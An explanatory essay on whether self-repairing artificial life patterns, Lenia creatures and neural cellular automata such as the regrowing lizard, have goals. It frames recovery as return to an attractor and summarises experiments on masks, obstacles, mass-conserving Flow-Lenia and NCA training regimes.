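# Attractors and goals in self-repairing artificial life patterns

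## The question, and the systems it is asked about

Artificial life studies lifelike behaviour in systems people build, most often computer simulations. Many of these simulations produce patterns that hold a shape, and some of the patterns repair themselves. If an experimenter erases part of one, it grows back, or if an obstacle deforms a moving one, it regains its shape and keeps moving. Researchers often write about a pattern that keeps itself going as if that were its goal. Whether they are right to do so is a question about goal-directedness in general, which philosophers were debating, with pendulums and marbles as examples, long before these simulations existed.

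The best-known of these pictures is a green lizard from *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, a simulation published in 2020 by Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson and Michael Levin. The simulation grows an image from a single cell. According to Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’*, visitors to the accompanying demonstration could erase a trail of pixels by sweeping the mouse through the lizard's body, and the lizard soon rebuilt itself.

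A marble pushed up the side of a bowl and released rolls down, overshoots a few times and comes to rest at the bottom, where it started. It does this whatever the direction of the push, as long as the push is too weak to send it over the rim. Both the lizard and the marble show recovery, meaning a return to an earlier shape or course after a disturbance. The term makes no claim about goals. Hardly anyone thinks that the marble is trying to get to the bottom. So what is the difference between the marble and the lizard, if there is one?

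### Attractors, basins and perturbations

The comparison uses a few terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time by a fixed rule. A system's state space is the set of all its possible configurations. The configuration of a marble in a narrow groove is its position and velocity, so its state space is a plane. The state space for a picture of 100 by 100 grey pixels has 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel. The whole picture is a single point in that space, and the point moves when the picture changes.

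An attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from nearby states and then stays in. The simplest kind is a single point. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* gives the example of a freely swinging pendulum, which loses speed and comes to rest at its lowest position wherever it began. A clock's pendulum, which a spring keeps going, has a cycle as its attractor. Different starting swings all settle into the same periodic motion, and the system repeats that loop of states for as long as the spring lasts.

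An attractor can also be a continuous family of states. A marble in a long, level gutter always rolls to the bottom but can come to rest anywhere along the gutter's length. Its position along the gutter is a free variable, a feature that can change while the system stays on its attractor. The marble rolls back after a push up the side but not after a push along the gutter. The moving patterns discussed below are more like the marble in the gutter than the one in the bowl. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) treat each of their moving patterns as one attractor that includes every position on the grid and every heading, so the same pattern travelling up and travelling left is in two states of a single attractor.

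An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all states from which a system ends up at that attractor. Principia Cybernetica Web compares attractors to lakes and basins to the land that drains into them. Where rain falls determines which lake it reaches, and near the watershed a small nudge is enough to send it to a different one. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define basins exactly, for a system in which a rule takes each state to the next. A state x belongs to the basin of a set A if, for every neighbourhood of A, the system starting at x stays inside that neighbourhood from some step onward. The system need not ever reach A exactly, and the definition does not depend on how the system came to be at x.

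A perturbation is a change imposed on a system's state or surroundings, such as erasing part of a pattern. Erasing pixels moves the system to a different point in its state space, and the rule then runs from there as it would from any other point. The pattern recovers if the new point is in the old basin, but not if it is outside.

### A ball with two wells

A small example with numbers makes this concrete. Picture a track with two dips, one at x = 1 and one at x = −1, and a hump between them at x = 0. Fill the track with thick syrup, so that the ball on it has no momentum worth counting and its velocity depends only on the slope where it sits. A simple law of this sort is

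x' = x − x³

where x is the position and x' the velocity. The ball stands still where x − x³ is zero, which happens at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1 the velocity is positive and the ball creeps right, towards 1. Beyond 1 the velocity is negative and the ball creeps back. So 1 is a point attractor and, by symmetry, so is −1. The hump at 0 is a place of rest but no attractor, since any displacement from it, however slight, grows. All positive positions make up the basin of 1 and all negative ones the basin of −1.

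If the ball rests at 1 and we push it to 0.2, its velocity there is 0.2 − 0.008 = 0.192, to the right. It reaches 0.49 after one unit of time, 0.83 after two and 0.97 after three, and after four it has recovered to within half a per cent of 1. If we instead push it from 1 to −0.2, its velocity is 0.192 to the left, and it passes through −0.49, −0.83 and −0.97 and settles at −1.

In both runs the ball went downhill from where it was. An onlooker who remembered where the ball had been could easily say that it found its way home the first time and failed to the second time, but nothing in the equation corresponds to "home" or to the difference between success and failure.

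Recovery time also depends on where in the basin the push ends. The ball takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.99 from 0.2, and about 6.6 from 0.01, which is right beside the hump. A slow recovery can therefore be a sign that the system almost failed to recover. Cool and colleagues interpret some of the long recoveries in their simulations this way.

A trained image can behave much like the system with two wells. Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026), in *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, studied a gecko, a relative of the green lizard, that switches between green and blue when it receives a signal. They set the pixels in the middle of the gecko to zero while it was blue. The body healed, but it came back green. Checking only the shape would have missed that the gecko had ended up in its other state, like the ball at −1.

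### The Game of Life

The lizard, the gecko and the moving patterns of Cool and colleagues all exist in cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which has a state and repeatedly updates it by a rule that depends only on the cell and its neighbourhood. Every cell follows the same rule, and no part of the system controls the rest. The most famous example is John Conway's Game of Life, which became popular in 1970. Its cells are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours among the eight around it comes alive, a live cell with two or three stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

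Three live cells in a row illustrate the rule. The two end cells have one live neighbour each and die. The middle cell has two and survives. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each and come alive. The row therefore becomes a column, and at the next step the column becomes a row again, forming a cycle of two states. If a stray live cell appears far away on the grid, it dies at once and the cycle continues, so the system returns to the cycle from at least a few other states. But if any one of the three cells is erased, the other two die at the next step. Patterns that survive real damage need a different sort of rule, or are at least much easier to find with one.

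### How Lenia updates

*Lenia* (Chan, 2019) describes a family of cellular automata that generalises the Game of Life to continuous states, space and time. Chan catalogued more than 400 kinds of localized pattern that keep their form. Such patterns are usually called "creatures", a term that implies neither life nor agency.

Each cell in Lenia holds a number between 0 and 1, and an update takes three steps.

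1. Take a weighted average of the values in a disc around the cell. The table of weights, which add up to 1, is the kernel. It usually has the form of one or more rings, so that cells at a middling distance count most.
2. Feed that average, u, into a growth function G, which returns a number between −1 and 1. G has its peak at one preferred value of u and falls away on both sides, so a neighbourhood can be too empty for growth and it can also be too full.
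3. Add a small fraction Δt of the growth to the cell's present value, and clip the result so that it stays between 0 and 1.

In symbols, with A for the grid of values, K for the kernel and ∗ for the weighted averaging:

A(t + Δt) = clip[ A(t) + Δt · G(K ∗ A(t)) ]

A common choice for G is a bell curve scaled to run from −1 to 1, G(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / (2σ²)) − 1, where μ is the neighbourhood average at which growth is highest and σ sets how gradually growth falls on either side of it. For Orbium, a small gliding disc and probably the best-known creature, Chan used μ = 0.15, σ = 0.016 and ten steps per unit of time (Δt = 0.1). Growth is then positive only when the average lies between about 0.131 and 0.169. A cell at 0.5 whose neighbourhood averages exactly 0.15 rises to 0.6 in one step. If the average is 0.20, the same cell drops to about 0.40.

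In empty space the average is 0, the growth is −1, and clipping holds the cell at 0. A faint smudge whose averages all stay under 0.131 fades away in the same way. The blank grid is therefore also an attractor with its own basin, and a creature "dies" of damage when the damage moves the system into that basin.

The Game of Life is a special case. To get it, Chan shrinks the disc to the nearest neighbours, sets the time step to 1, and gives each neighbour a weight of 1 and the cell itself a weight of 0.5, for a total of 8.5. Growth is +1 when the average is between 0.28 and 0.42 and −1 otherwise. A live cell with two live neighbours averages 2.5/8.5, or 0.29, a dead cell with three averages 0.35, and a live cell with three averages 0.41. No other combination falls in that range, so these are exactly the cells that are alive at the next step.

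Two features of the rule are relevant to the question of goals. It has no memory, since the next grid depends only on the present one. It also has no term for a creature. K, G and Δt include neither Orbium's outline nor any measure of how far the present grid is from containing an Orbium.

### How a neural cellular automaton updates

In a neural cellular automaton, or NCA, nobody writes the rule by hand. It is a small neural network, the same one in every cell, which reads only nearby cells. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) puts the update in one line:

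xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + f(Xᵢ(t))

Here xᵢ is the state of cell i, Xᵢ is the collected state of its neighbourhood, and f is the network. The form is close to Lenia's, with a present value plus a correction that depends on the surroundings, but f has thousands of adjustable numbers, while Lenia's growth function has two.

Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, describe a standard version, which follows the 2020 design and grows a lizard on a grid of 72 by 72 cells. Each cell carries 16 numbers, or channels. Four are the red, green, blue and opacity that a viewer sees. The other twelve are hidden and have no assigned meaning, but cells can use them as memory or to signal one another. At each step, a cell takes in three numbers for each channel: its own value, and how much the channel changes from left to right and from top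 to bottom across the surrounding 3 by 3 block. The network passes these 48 numbers through a layer of 128 units and returns 16 numbers, which the cell adds to its channels. A cell with no sufficiently opaque cell in its 3 by 3 block counts as dead, and all its channels go to zero.

In an NCA, unlike in Lenia, each cell randomly applies or skips its update at each step, with even odds in the original design. The same damaged lizard can therefore recover along a slightly different path each time. Strictly, an NCA's attractor is a region that the system reaches and stays in on nearly every run, rather than a single unchanging grid. The hidden channels keep fluctuating after the picture looks finished, and Masumori and colleagues found that they do so even when every cell updates at every step.

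The network has about 8,000 adjustable numbers (the Game of Life would fit into a network with 25, according to Quanta Magazine). Programmers set these numbers by training. They let the grid grow, compare the result with a target image, and adjust the network to shrink the difference. In some versions, they also deliberately damage the grid during training. An image of the lizard is therefore used to make an NCA, whereas Lenia's rule never had an image to match. After training, though, no cell holds a copy of the image, and no step of the update compares the grid with it.

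### The deflationary argument

With these pieces in place, the doubt about goals fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Self-repair in these patterns is convergence to an attractor.
2. A ball in a bowl also converges to an attractor.
3. The ball has no goal.
4. Nothing that matters to having a goal separates the two.

So self-repair shows no goal.

The argument is deflationary because it challenges only what people infer from the observations, not the observations themselves. Its conclusion is limited to what recovery shows, so other evidence might still show that a pattern has a goal.

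Premise 1 is fairly well supported. Cool and colleagues identify each of their Lenia creatures with an attractor and count a creature as recovered when its profile of cell values returns to the range it shows when undisturbed. Masumori and colleagues describe damage to their lizard as a displacement in state space, followed by a gradual return. Nobody has mapped a whole basin for either kind of system, and Cool and colleagues call exhaustive enumeration intractable for Lenia, but the premise doesn't require a map. If anything, it is too easy to satisfy, because almost any process that reliably returns to its earlier state will fit the description.

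In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau describes how a mammal's blood stays at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, each at a rate that changes when the concentration drifts. The blood settles back to a steady state, as the marble in the bowl does, but Bedau counts the blood system as genuinely goal-directed and denies that the marble has a goal. The first three premises are as true of the blood as they are of the lizard. If Bedau is right about the blood, premise 4 must be false in that case, and something does separate the blood from the marble. Convergence therefore can't show that a system has a goal or that it lacks one. It remains open whether Lenia creatures and NCAs have whatever the blood has that the marble lacks.

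One of the two obvious ways to resist the argument is to reject premise 3 and grant that the ball has a goal, if only a very slight one. Bedau calls this move radical and describes its consequences. Systems that settle into equilibrium are everywhere, so nearly everything would have a goal and the word would no longer distinguish anything. A malfunctioning system would also count as directed at whatever wrong state it had got stuck in. The gecko that healed in the wrong colour would have had green as its goal from the moment of the damage, and there would be no sense in which it had gone wrong. Cool and colleagues suggest a milder version, a continuum of goal-directedness that includes both the ball in its bowl and Lenia creatures. This keeps the distinctions as matters of degree, but it still needs an account of what the continuum measures.

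Or one may reject premise 4 by naming a difference. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor of a system far from equilibrium, which excludes things that merely run down to rest. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* similarly distinguishes a stable system, which returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, from a goal-directed one, which must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. This distinction is natural for animals and thermostats but awkward for Lenia, whose update rule has no quantity equivalent to energy, and Cool and colleagues object that the criterion would exclude their creatures however rich their behaviour was. Other proposals base the difference on feedback, how improbable the end state is, whether talk of goals helps anyone predict the system, or how the system came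 to be as it is.

Differences between the lizard of Masumori and colleagues and a ball in syrup are easy to find, but it is much harder to find one that bears on whether either has a goal. The lizard's state contains 72 × 72 × 16 = 82,944 numbers, and the ball's contains one. A larger state is not enough to give a system a goal, because 82,944 separate bowls with a ball in each would have as many numbers as the lizard and no more of a goal than one bowl. Adding local interaction is not enough either. If weak springs linked neighbouring balls, each ball's motion would depend on the balls around it, and the system would still settle after a shove, but it would have no more of a goal than before.

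## How Lenia creatures respond to disturbance

Chan called the creatures in his catalogue resilient and adaptive, but Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, note that earlier work on Lenia did not specifically test for robustness, and that its moving patterns were typically fragile when something hit them. A creature's response depends a good deal on which creature it is and how the experimenter disturbs it.

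### A region that cells cannot read

Cool and colleagues wanted a disturbance that takes information away from a creature without putting anything in its place. Setting part of the grid to zero would not do this, because zero is a value like any other and nearby cells would include it in their averages. They instead left the hidden cells out of the average altogether. If B is a mask that equals 1 at hidden cells and 0 elsewhere, a cell's neighbourhood average becomes

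U = [K ∗ (A · (1 − B))] / [K ∗ (1 − B)]

The numerator is the weighted sum of the visible cells' values. The denominator is the share of the kernel's weight that falls on visible cells, and dividing by it compensates for the weight that falls on hidden ones. The growth function and clipping then work as usual. If no cells are hidden inside a cell's disc, the denominator is 1 and the ordinary Lenia rule applies.

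The formula fills in the hidden part of a neighbourhood with the average of the visible part. This changes nothing if the two parts are alike, but at the edge of a creature they usually aren't. For example, an Orbium cell grows fastest when its average is exactly 0.15. If a mask hides a patch of empty space that carries a quarter of the kernel's weight, the weighted sum stays at 0.15, because the empty cells added nothing to it. But the sum is now divided by 0.75, so the average rises to 0.20. That is far too high for growth, and the cell loses almost 0.1 in the next step instead of gaining 0.1. Hiding empty space with only 11 or 12 per cent of the weight would turn this cell's growth into decay. A cell slightly further out, with a true average of 0.12, would normally shrink, but the same quarter-weight mask raises its average to 0.16 and it grows. A masked region therefore pushes some cells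 at a creature's edge towards decay and others towards growth, which makes it hard to tell from single cells what the whole body will do.

### What counts as the same creature

To tell whether a creature has recovered, an experimenter needs a test of whether the pattern on the grid is still that creature, and Lenia's rule doesn't provide one. *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space* (Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact definition of a soliton, a localized pattern that keeps its form as it travels, among the field's open problems.

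Cool and colleagues built a test of whether a pattern is still the same creature, regardless of its position and heading. They sort all the nonzero cell values on the grid from highest to lowest and call this list the pattern's profile. The distance between two patterns is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries in their profiles. For example, profiles of (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) are about 0.07 apart. For each creature, they computed a median profile from 5,400 snapshots of undisturbed runs in 90 directions. They used the largest distance between this median and any snapshot as the threshold for still counting as that creature.

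A disturbed creature counts as recovered once its distance from the median profile, averaged over five consecutive frames, is below the threshold. It counts as dead if the sum of all cell values drops below 0.01. Any other outcome is labeled "not recovered", including explosion, in which growth scatters matter across the grid, and metamorphosis, in which the creature turns into another pattern.

The experimenters chose both the profile and the threshold, and different choices would put the boundary elsewhere. Sorting discards the values' positions, so an Orbium with its cells shuffled at random would be at distance zero from the original. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that different patterns can have the same profile, but report that the measure reliably separates a creature from a blank grid, an explosion or a metamorphosis. This is plausible, since a shuffled Orbium is unlikely to keep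 an Orbium's profile for five frames. The threshold seems more arbitrary, because the single most unusual of the 5,400 snapshots determines it. A creature whose undisturbed form fluctuates widely can therefore count as recovered at a greater distance than one whose form is nearly constant.

### Three creatures turn and one dies

The four test creatures, the Orbium and three others coded S1s, K4s and K6s, came from Chan's catalogue. All four travel without pulsing, and each has its own version of the rule. The researchers ran them on a finer grid than Chan's so they could disturb small parts of the body.

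In the main experiment, each creature started at the centre of one of ten environments containing masked regions of various sizes, spacings and shapes. Each run lasted 2,000 steps. Cool and colleagues tested every creature in every environment at 360 starting headings, for a total of 14,400 runs. The Orbium, K4s and K6s tended to turn away from the masked regions. The researchers named this behaviour agnosiophobia, "fear of the unknown", but they attribute it to the dynamics that maintain the creature's shape and find no representation of danger in it.

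The Orbium survived longest on average. It travels in a straight line until the discs of its active cells begin to overlap a masked region. If the region is to its front right, it starts to rotate left, and does so harder as it gets closer. Because each cell's disc extends well beyond the cell, the turn begins before any of the body is inside the region. The Orbium does best when it approaches at an angle rather than head-on.

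Of the other two survivors, K6s often runs along the edge of a masked region without turning away, and it tolerates long stretches with much of its surroundings hidden. K4s also follows edges, and shoots off in a new direction when the edge ends. In some head-on encounters it collapses into a different, oscillating shape, then re-forms and travels back the way it came. An experimenter who stopped the run midway would have recorded a change into a different creature. S1s usually dies on meeting a masked region.

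### Where on the body a disturbance matters

To find out why the creatures differ, Cool and colleagues placed a permanent masked square of 3 by 3 cells on a creature's body. They repeated this for every active cell to map where on each body a small disturbance kills the creature, turns it or has very little effect.

In all four creatures, a mask on the right flank generally produces a turn to the left, and a mask on the left flank produces a turn to the right. The layout of the maps varies much more from creature to creature.

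- In the Orbium, lethal spots form a thin strip at the centre of the leading edge and widen into the core. Ahead of them lie spots that cause turns, some of almost 180 degrees.
- K4s has only scattered lethal spots, also behind an area that causes turns. Neighbouring spots can have very different effects, with one producing a gentle turn and the next a complete reversal. Its core and rear recover quickly.
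- In K6s no spot is lethal, although some along its axis of symmetry lead to explosion or metamorphosis. Its turns are comparatively weak.
- S1s is lethal along most of its front, so an obstacle ahead is likely to reach a deadly spot before it has reached one that would turn the creature.

The researchers also plotted each turn against how long the recovery took and how far the creature's profile strayed during it. Large turns occurred only in slow, distorted recoveries, but many such recoveries left the heading almost unchanged. The spots on the body where a disturbance causes a large turn lie next to those where it kills or permanently changes the creature.

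Cool and colleagues interpret this in terms of basins. A mask on a quiet spot moves the system a short way from the attractor, and the system comes straight back. A mask on a lethal spot moves it out of the basin. A mask on a turning spot leaves it inside the basin but close to the boundary, where recovery is slow, as it was for the ball in syrup beside the hump. This explanation fits the recovery times well, but nobody has located the boundary, so they are inferring closeness in state space from closeness on the body.

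The paper's explanation also covers the odd case of K6s, the creature that no single mask could kill. On this account, K6s turns weakly because small disturbances never push it near a lethal boundary. If that is right, the ability to steer around a hazard and the risk of dying from it come from the same part of the basin, and a sturdier creature may be worse at navigating.

### Shape comes back, heading does not

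After a disturbance, nothing pulls a Lenia creature back to its original heading, because no heading is closer to the attractor than any other. The kernel is the same in all directions and the rule is the same everywhere on the grid, so if an Orbium can glide north, a rotated Orbium can glide north-east just as well, apart from small effects of the square cells.

Being able to travel in any direction is not enough to make a creature steer, since S1s can do this too and it dies. Steering also requires a coupling between shape and heading, so that a disturbance to the shape changes the heading. The Orbium's basin is like a gutter with a warped side, where a marble pushed up the side rolls back down further along, at a distance that depends on where it was pushed. In S1s the coupling is weak, and the creature's vulnerable front limits how much the coupling can help.

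Lenia creatures return to the same shape after many different deformations, but their final heading depends on the deformation. Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality, from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy's term for reaching the same end state from many starting states. Avoidance depends on the change in heading, because a creature that recovered its old heading along with its shape would move back towards the region that had just deformed it.

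This explains how a creature can turn and survive, but not why it turns away from the hazard. If a creature's body is its own mirror image and a mask on the right makes it turn left, the symmetry of the rule means that a mask on the left must make it turn right. But a creature that turned towards every mask would also satisfy this symmetry. Cool and colleagues state that the direction could have been different and that it is a fixed property of each creature. They also don't know why some rules produce the coupling and others do not.

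All four creatures did turn away, though, which would have a one in sixteen chance of happening if each creature's direction were a separate coin toss. That is weak evidence that something common to Lenia creatures favours turning away, and it's weaker still because the four rules have the same general form. The experiments covered one kind of disturbance, with body masks of a single size. However, no one had selected the creatures for their response to masks, so the avoidance at least didn't come from researchers filtering out creatures that failed.

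### Searching for creatures that survive obstacles

Hamon and colleagues, including Chan, selected for survival. They automated a search to find out whether any Lenia rules let a moving pattern get through a field of solid obstacles.

Their version of Lenia has two layers, one for obstacles and one for the creature. A fixed rule gives strongly negative growth wherever there is an obstacle, so no matter can persist there. The creature's rules don't depend on the obstacle layer, so an obstacle has no effect at a distance and only destroys the parts of the creature that touch it. This is a harsher disturbance than a mask, and the researchers compare it to touch.

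Moving creatures are especially vulnerable to such damage. *Learning Sensorimotor Capabilities in Cellular Automata*, an early account of the project, explains that a Lenia pattern moves by growing at the front and dying at the back. The pattern explodes if growth outpaces death and vanishes if death outpaces growth. An obstacle that destroys part of one side upsets this balance.

The search adjusted a starting patch of 40 by 40 cells and about 130 numbers that define ten kernels and growth functions. It is based on an intrinsically motivated goal exploration process. Here, a "goal" is a grid position, picked by the search program, where the pattern's centre of mass should be after 50 steps. The simulation itself does not use this target.

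1. Try 40 random settings and record where each resulting pattern ends up.
2. Pick a target position, usually a little beyond those already reached.
3. Take the stored setting whose pattern came nearest to the target, and in four rounds out of five change it at random.
4. Simulate 50 steps with eight randomly placed obstacles, and measure the squared difference between the final grid and a disc at the target position. Adjust the settings by gradient descent, which means changing every number slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeat with new obstacles.
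5. Test the result on 20 obstacle layouts, store it, and return to step 2, for 120 rounds.

The diversity search picks many different targets, and the curriculum moves them gradually outwards. The curriculum is necessary because, if the pattern and the disc don't overlap, moving the pattern slightly nearer doesn't change the squared difference in step 4, so gradient descent gets no information about which way to move the pattern. Obstacles filled only the right half of the grid, so early patterns learned to move in open space and later ones had to get past obstacles to reach their targets.

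Ten runs of the guided search produced 1,600 settings, of which 486 gave stable moving creatures. The researchers then tested each of these in 50 simulations of 2,000 steps with 24 obstacles, one of them placed in the creature's path. They called a creature a "sensorimotor agent" if it survived at least 95 per cent of the time, and 261 did. Random search with the same computing budget of 117,000 simulations found 30 moving creatures, 20 of which passed. Moving creatures from random search were therefore no less likely to pass than those from the guided search, but the guided search found far more of them. It also found faster-moving ones, including all 91 that averaged more than one cell per step among obstacles. Results varied widely between the ten runs, with two producing 183 of the 261 sensorimotor agents and one producing none.

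A pattern survived these tests if, at the end of the simulation, it had some mass but filled no more than about a tenth of the grid, its average mass had changed by no more than a factor of about two, and it formed a single connected body. These conditions don't compare the pattern's shape with its earlier shape, so a creature that changed permanently into another stable form would count as surviving. In the mask experiments, Cool and colleagues would have recorded that change as a metamorphosis rather than a recovery.

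### Disturbances outside the training

The search used eight stationary discs and 50 steps. The creatures it found survived 40 times as long, and they survived several disturbances not included in training. An earlier version of the study, *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024), gave detailed scores for the ten fastest robust creatures from the guided search, from random search and from Chan's hand-found collection. Apart from the speeds, the numbers below are average shares of simulations survived.

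| Test | Guided search | Random search | Hand-found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed among obstacles (cells per step) | 1.94 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 48 stationary obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Obstacles moving 1/2 cell per step | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Each cell updates only 20% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
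| Strong random noise in every update (1.4) | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Strongest noise in the starting patch (4.5) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Body shrunk to 15% of its size | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Many of the hand-found creatures, including the original Orbium, often die when they hit one of these obstacles, but the ten best did almost as well as the trained creatures when the obstacles stood still. Their low speed probably helped. At 0.34 cells per step, a creature covers about 680 cells in 2,000 steps, while the trained creatures covered nearly 3,900 and must have run into far more obstacles. Low speed doesn't prevent collisions when the obstacles move, and almost all the hand-found creatures died when the obstacles moved at one cell per step.

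Under heavy noise in the updates, the order reversed, with hand-found creatures surviving in more than half of the simulations and trained ones in 3 per cent. Training can therefore make a creature more robust to one kind of disturbance without making it more robust to others. A creature's basin of attraction can extend far in the directions in which obstacles push it and only a short way in others.

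Hamon and colleagues also repeated the search without obstacles. The resulting creatures were faster in open space but much less robust, especially against moving obstacles. They were also less robust than equally fast creatures from the original search, so the robustness comes at least partly from training on obstacles. The comparison with hand-found creatures is harder to interpret because the rules differ as well as the training, with one kernel in Orbium's rule and ten in the trained rules. *Learning Sensorimotor Capabilities in Cellular Automata* mentions a hand-found creature with several kernels that withstood walls, but only with smaller time steps.

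In another test, the experimenters paused a simulation with no obstacles, erased part of a trained creature and let the simulation continue. The creature regrew the missing part and changed direction. Cool and colleagues found the same combination with masks, in creatures with different rules and after a different kind of damage. The change of direction is a little surprising, since the training had rewarded reaching a particular place. However, the trained kernels are as symmetrical as Chan's, so the rules cannot favour one compass direction. Only the starting patch sets the creature's initial heading, and the rules cannot restore that heading once a disturbance has changed it.

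Hamon and colleagues also observed several situations without scoring them. Trained creatures found their way out of some dead ends. When two creatures met, they usually stayed separate, although the training had never put two on the same grid. The researchers suspect that a rule that keeps a creature from growing too large also keeps it from merging with a neighbour. Occasionally a collision produced a third creature. This apparently happened when one of the two was regrowing just after hitting a wall, and the surplus matter broke off and developed into a complete body. Among the starting patches they tried, a large disc split into several creatures and a disc of the usual size with uneven shading grew into the normal form, but many smaller or perfectly even discs died out.

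### When matter cannot vanish

A Lenia creature has to avoid both vanishing and exploding, and the range between them can be narrow. Hudcová and colleagues started simulations from patches of random noise of different sizes. In the rules that had moving creatures, small patches tended to die out and large ones tended to spread over the whole grid. Moving creatures appeared mostly near the transition between these two outcomes.

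Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, removed both dangers by changing the rule. In ordinary Lenia, growth adds to a cell's value without taking anything from other cells, and decay destroys what it removes. Flow-Lenia computes the same kernels and growth functions but uses the result, U, as a map of how strongly each place attracts matter. Matter then flows across the grid, with a velocity in each cell of

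F = (1 − α)∇U − α∇A

where ∇U points towards more attractive places and −∇A points towards less crowded ones. The weight α is the square of the cell's mass divided by a critical mass, with an upper limit of 1. In a cell at half the critical mass, α is 0.25 and attraction mostly decides the direction. At the critical mass α is 1, and matter only spreads out. Each cell sends its entire content to a small square centred on the point to which the flow leads, and the cells under that square divide the content according to how much of the square covers each of them. If a cell holds 0.6 and half of the square covers one neighbour, that neighbour gets 0.3 and the other cells under the square get 0.3 between them. The total never changes.

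Patterns persist much more often in Flow-Lenia than in Lenia. Plantec and colleagues took 105 random sets of rule parameters and ran each in both systems for 150 steps from a random patch. Most of the Lenia runs produced blank or exploding grids, while most of the Flow-Lenia runs produced compact, localized patterns. They also produced Flow-Lenia creatures that travel through obstacles, using a simple evolutionary search instead of the elaborate method of Hamon and colleagues. When they used the same search to get directed motion in ordinary Lenia, it found only exploding patterns.

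Much of this persistence comes from conservation of mass, regardless of what the pattern does. Once there is matter on the grid, it can neither vanish nor grow without limit. Any Flow-Lenia pattern that began with a suitable amount of matter, even a shapeless smear, would therefore meet the mass conditions in the survival test of Hamon and colleagues. Plantec and colleagues warn against comparing obstacle results between Lenia and Flow-Lenia, because their Flow-Lenia creatures are inherently more robust. A Lenia creature that survives a collision has regained a balance it could have lost, whereas the matter of a Flow-Lenia creature could not have disappeared.

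In Flow-Lenia, the flow rule makes matter stay together, take a particular form and travel. Mass conservation alone does not ensure this, and Plantec and colleagues found a few settings in which the matter scattered. A fair test of recovery in Flow-Lenia would therefore have to measure form or movement rather than mass.

When an experimenter erases part of a Lenia creature, the rule can create new matter to replace it. Flow-Lenia conserves mass, so a creature there cannot replace the erased matter without a supply from outside. At best, it can close up into a smaller body. Some of the creatures that Plantec and colleagues found do come in different sizes, with features that vary with their total mass.

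In one variant of Flow-Lenia, creatures lose mass at a fixed rate and can replace it only by touching patches of food, which turn into matter on contact, or by converting the matter of other creatures. A compact pattern that stays in place and touches neither food nor other creatures will waste away, even if it holds its shape well. Plantec and colleagues used this variant to study evolution in simulations of 500,000 steps, not to measure recovery from damage.

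## How neural cellular automata regrow a damaged pattern

Programmers train a neural cellular automaton to produce a picture they choose, and how well the picture repairs itself depends largely on which starting states they include in training.

### Growing a picture from one cell

Mordvintsev and colleagues trained their network by repeating a short procedure thousands of times.

1. Place a single live cell, the seed, on an empty grid.
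2. Run the automaton for a random number of steps, between 64 and 96.
3. Compare the result with the target pattern, pixel by pixel, and combine the differences into one error score.
4. Use backpropagation, which traces the error back through every step of the run, to calculate how a slight change in each of the network's numbers would have changed the score. Then adjust the numbers by gradient descent, as in the search for robust Lenia creatures.

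Because the number of steps is random, the network can't score well consistently by getting the picture right for only an instant. A lizard that is perfect at step 80 but starting to fall apart by step 85 will score badly on many runs. The score doesn't include the twelve hidden channels, which can take any values that help produce the picture.

### What the pool and the damage add

Mordvintsev and colleagues called this basic procedure the "growing" regime. Nothing after step 96 affects the score, so how the pattern behaves later is left to chance. Some of their patterns exploded, some decayed and some were almost stable. Stovold (2023), in *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals*, used the same regime to train one network to grow six figures (a heart and a gecko, each in three colours). Values in the seed determined which figure grew. Training runs lasted up to 200 steps, and by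 then all six figures looked right. When the runs continued to step 1,000, figures tended to disintegrate, sprout other figures or change into them. For example, a blue heart sprouted a green one and then turned red.

A network can reliably grow a picture that is not an attractor. The growing regime trains the path from one starting state, and that path only has to pass close to the target at about the right time.

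The "persistent" regime adds a sample pool that stores the final grid from each run, and later runs start from grids drawn at random from it. A later replication of the code keeps 1,024 grids in the pool by default and draws eight at a time. Many runs therefore start from a finished lizard, and the network gets a bad score if it spoils one. The pool also reduces the computation needed to train over long lifetimes, because a grid that has been through ten runs is between 640 and 960 steps old, but backpropagation never traces more than 96 steps at once. Programmers keep adding fresh seeds because a network trained only on finished lizards could lose the ability to grow one.

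In the "regenerating" regime, the programmers erase part of some of the grids sampled from the pool before the run begins, usually by cutting out a circle. The score still compares the whole picture with the whole target, so the network has to fill the hole to score well. Training with the pool gives the lizard pattern a basin of attraction, and training on damaged grids widens that basin to include lizards with holes in them.

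### Regrowth without training for it

All three kinds of model can repair some damage, but to different degrees. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that some growing models regenerate parts of the pattern, even though they were trained neither to maintain it nor to repair it. Persistent models often regenerate to some extent, and regenerating models do it much better, especially when the damage is near the centre. Training on damage therefore strengthened an ability that some of the networks already had. According to Quanta Magazine, Mordvintsev also had butterfly patterns that regenerated without being trained to.

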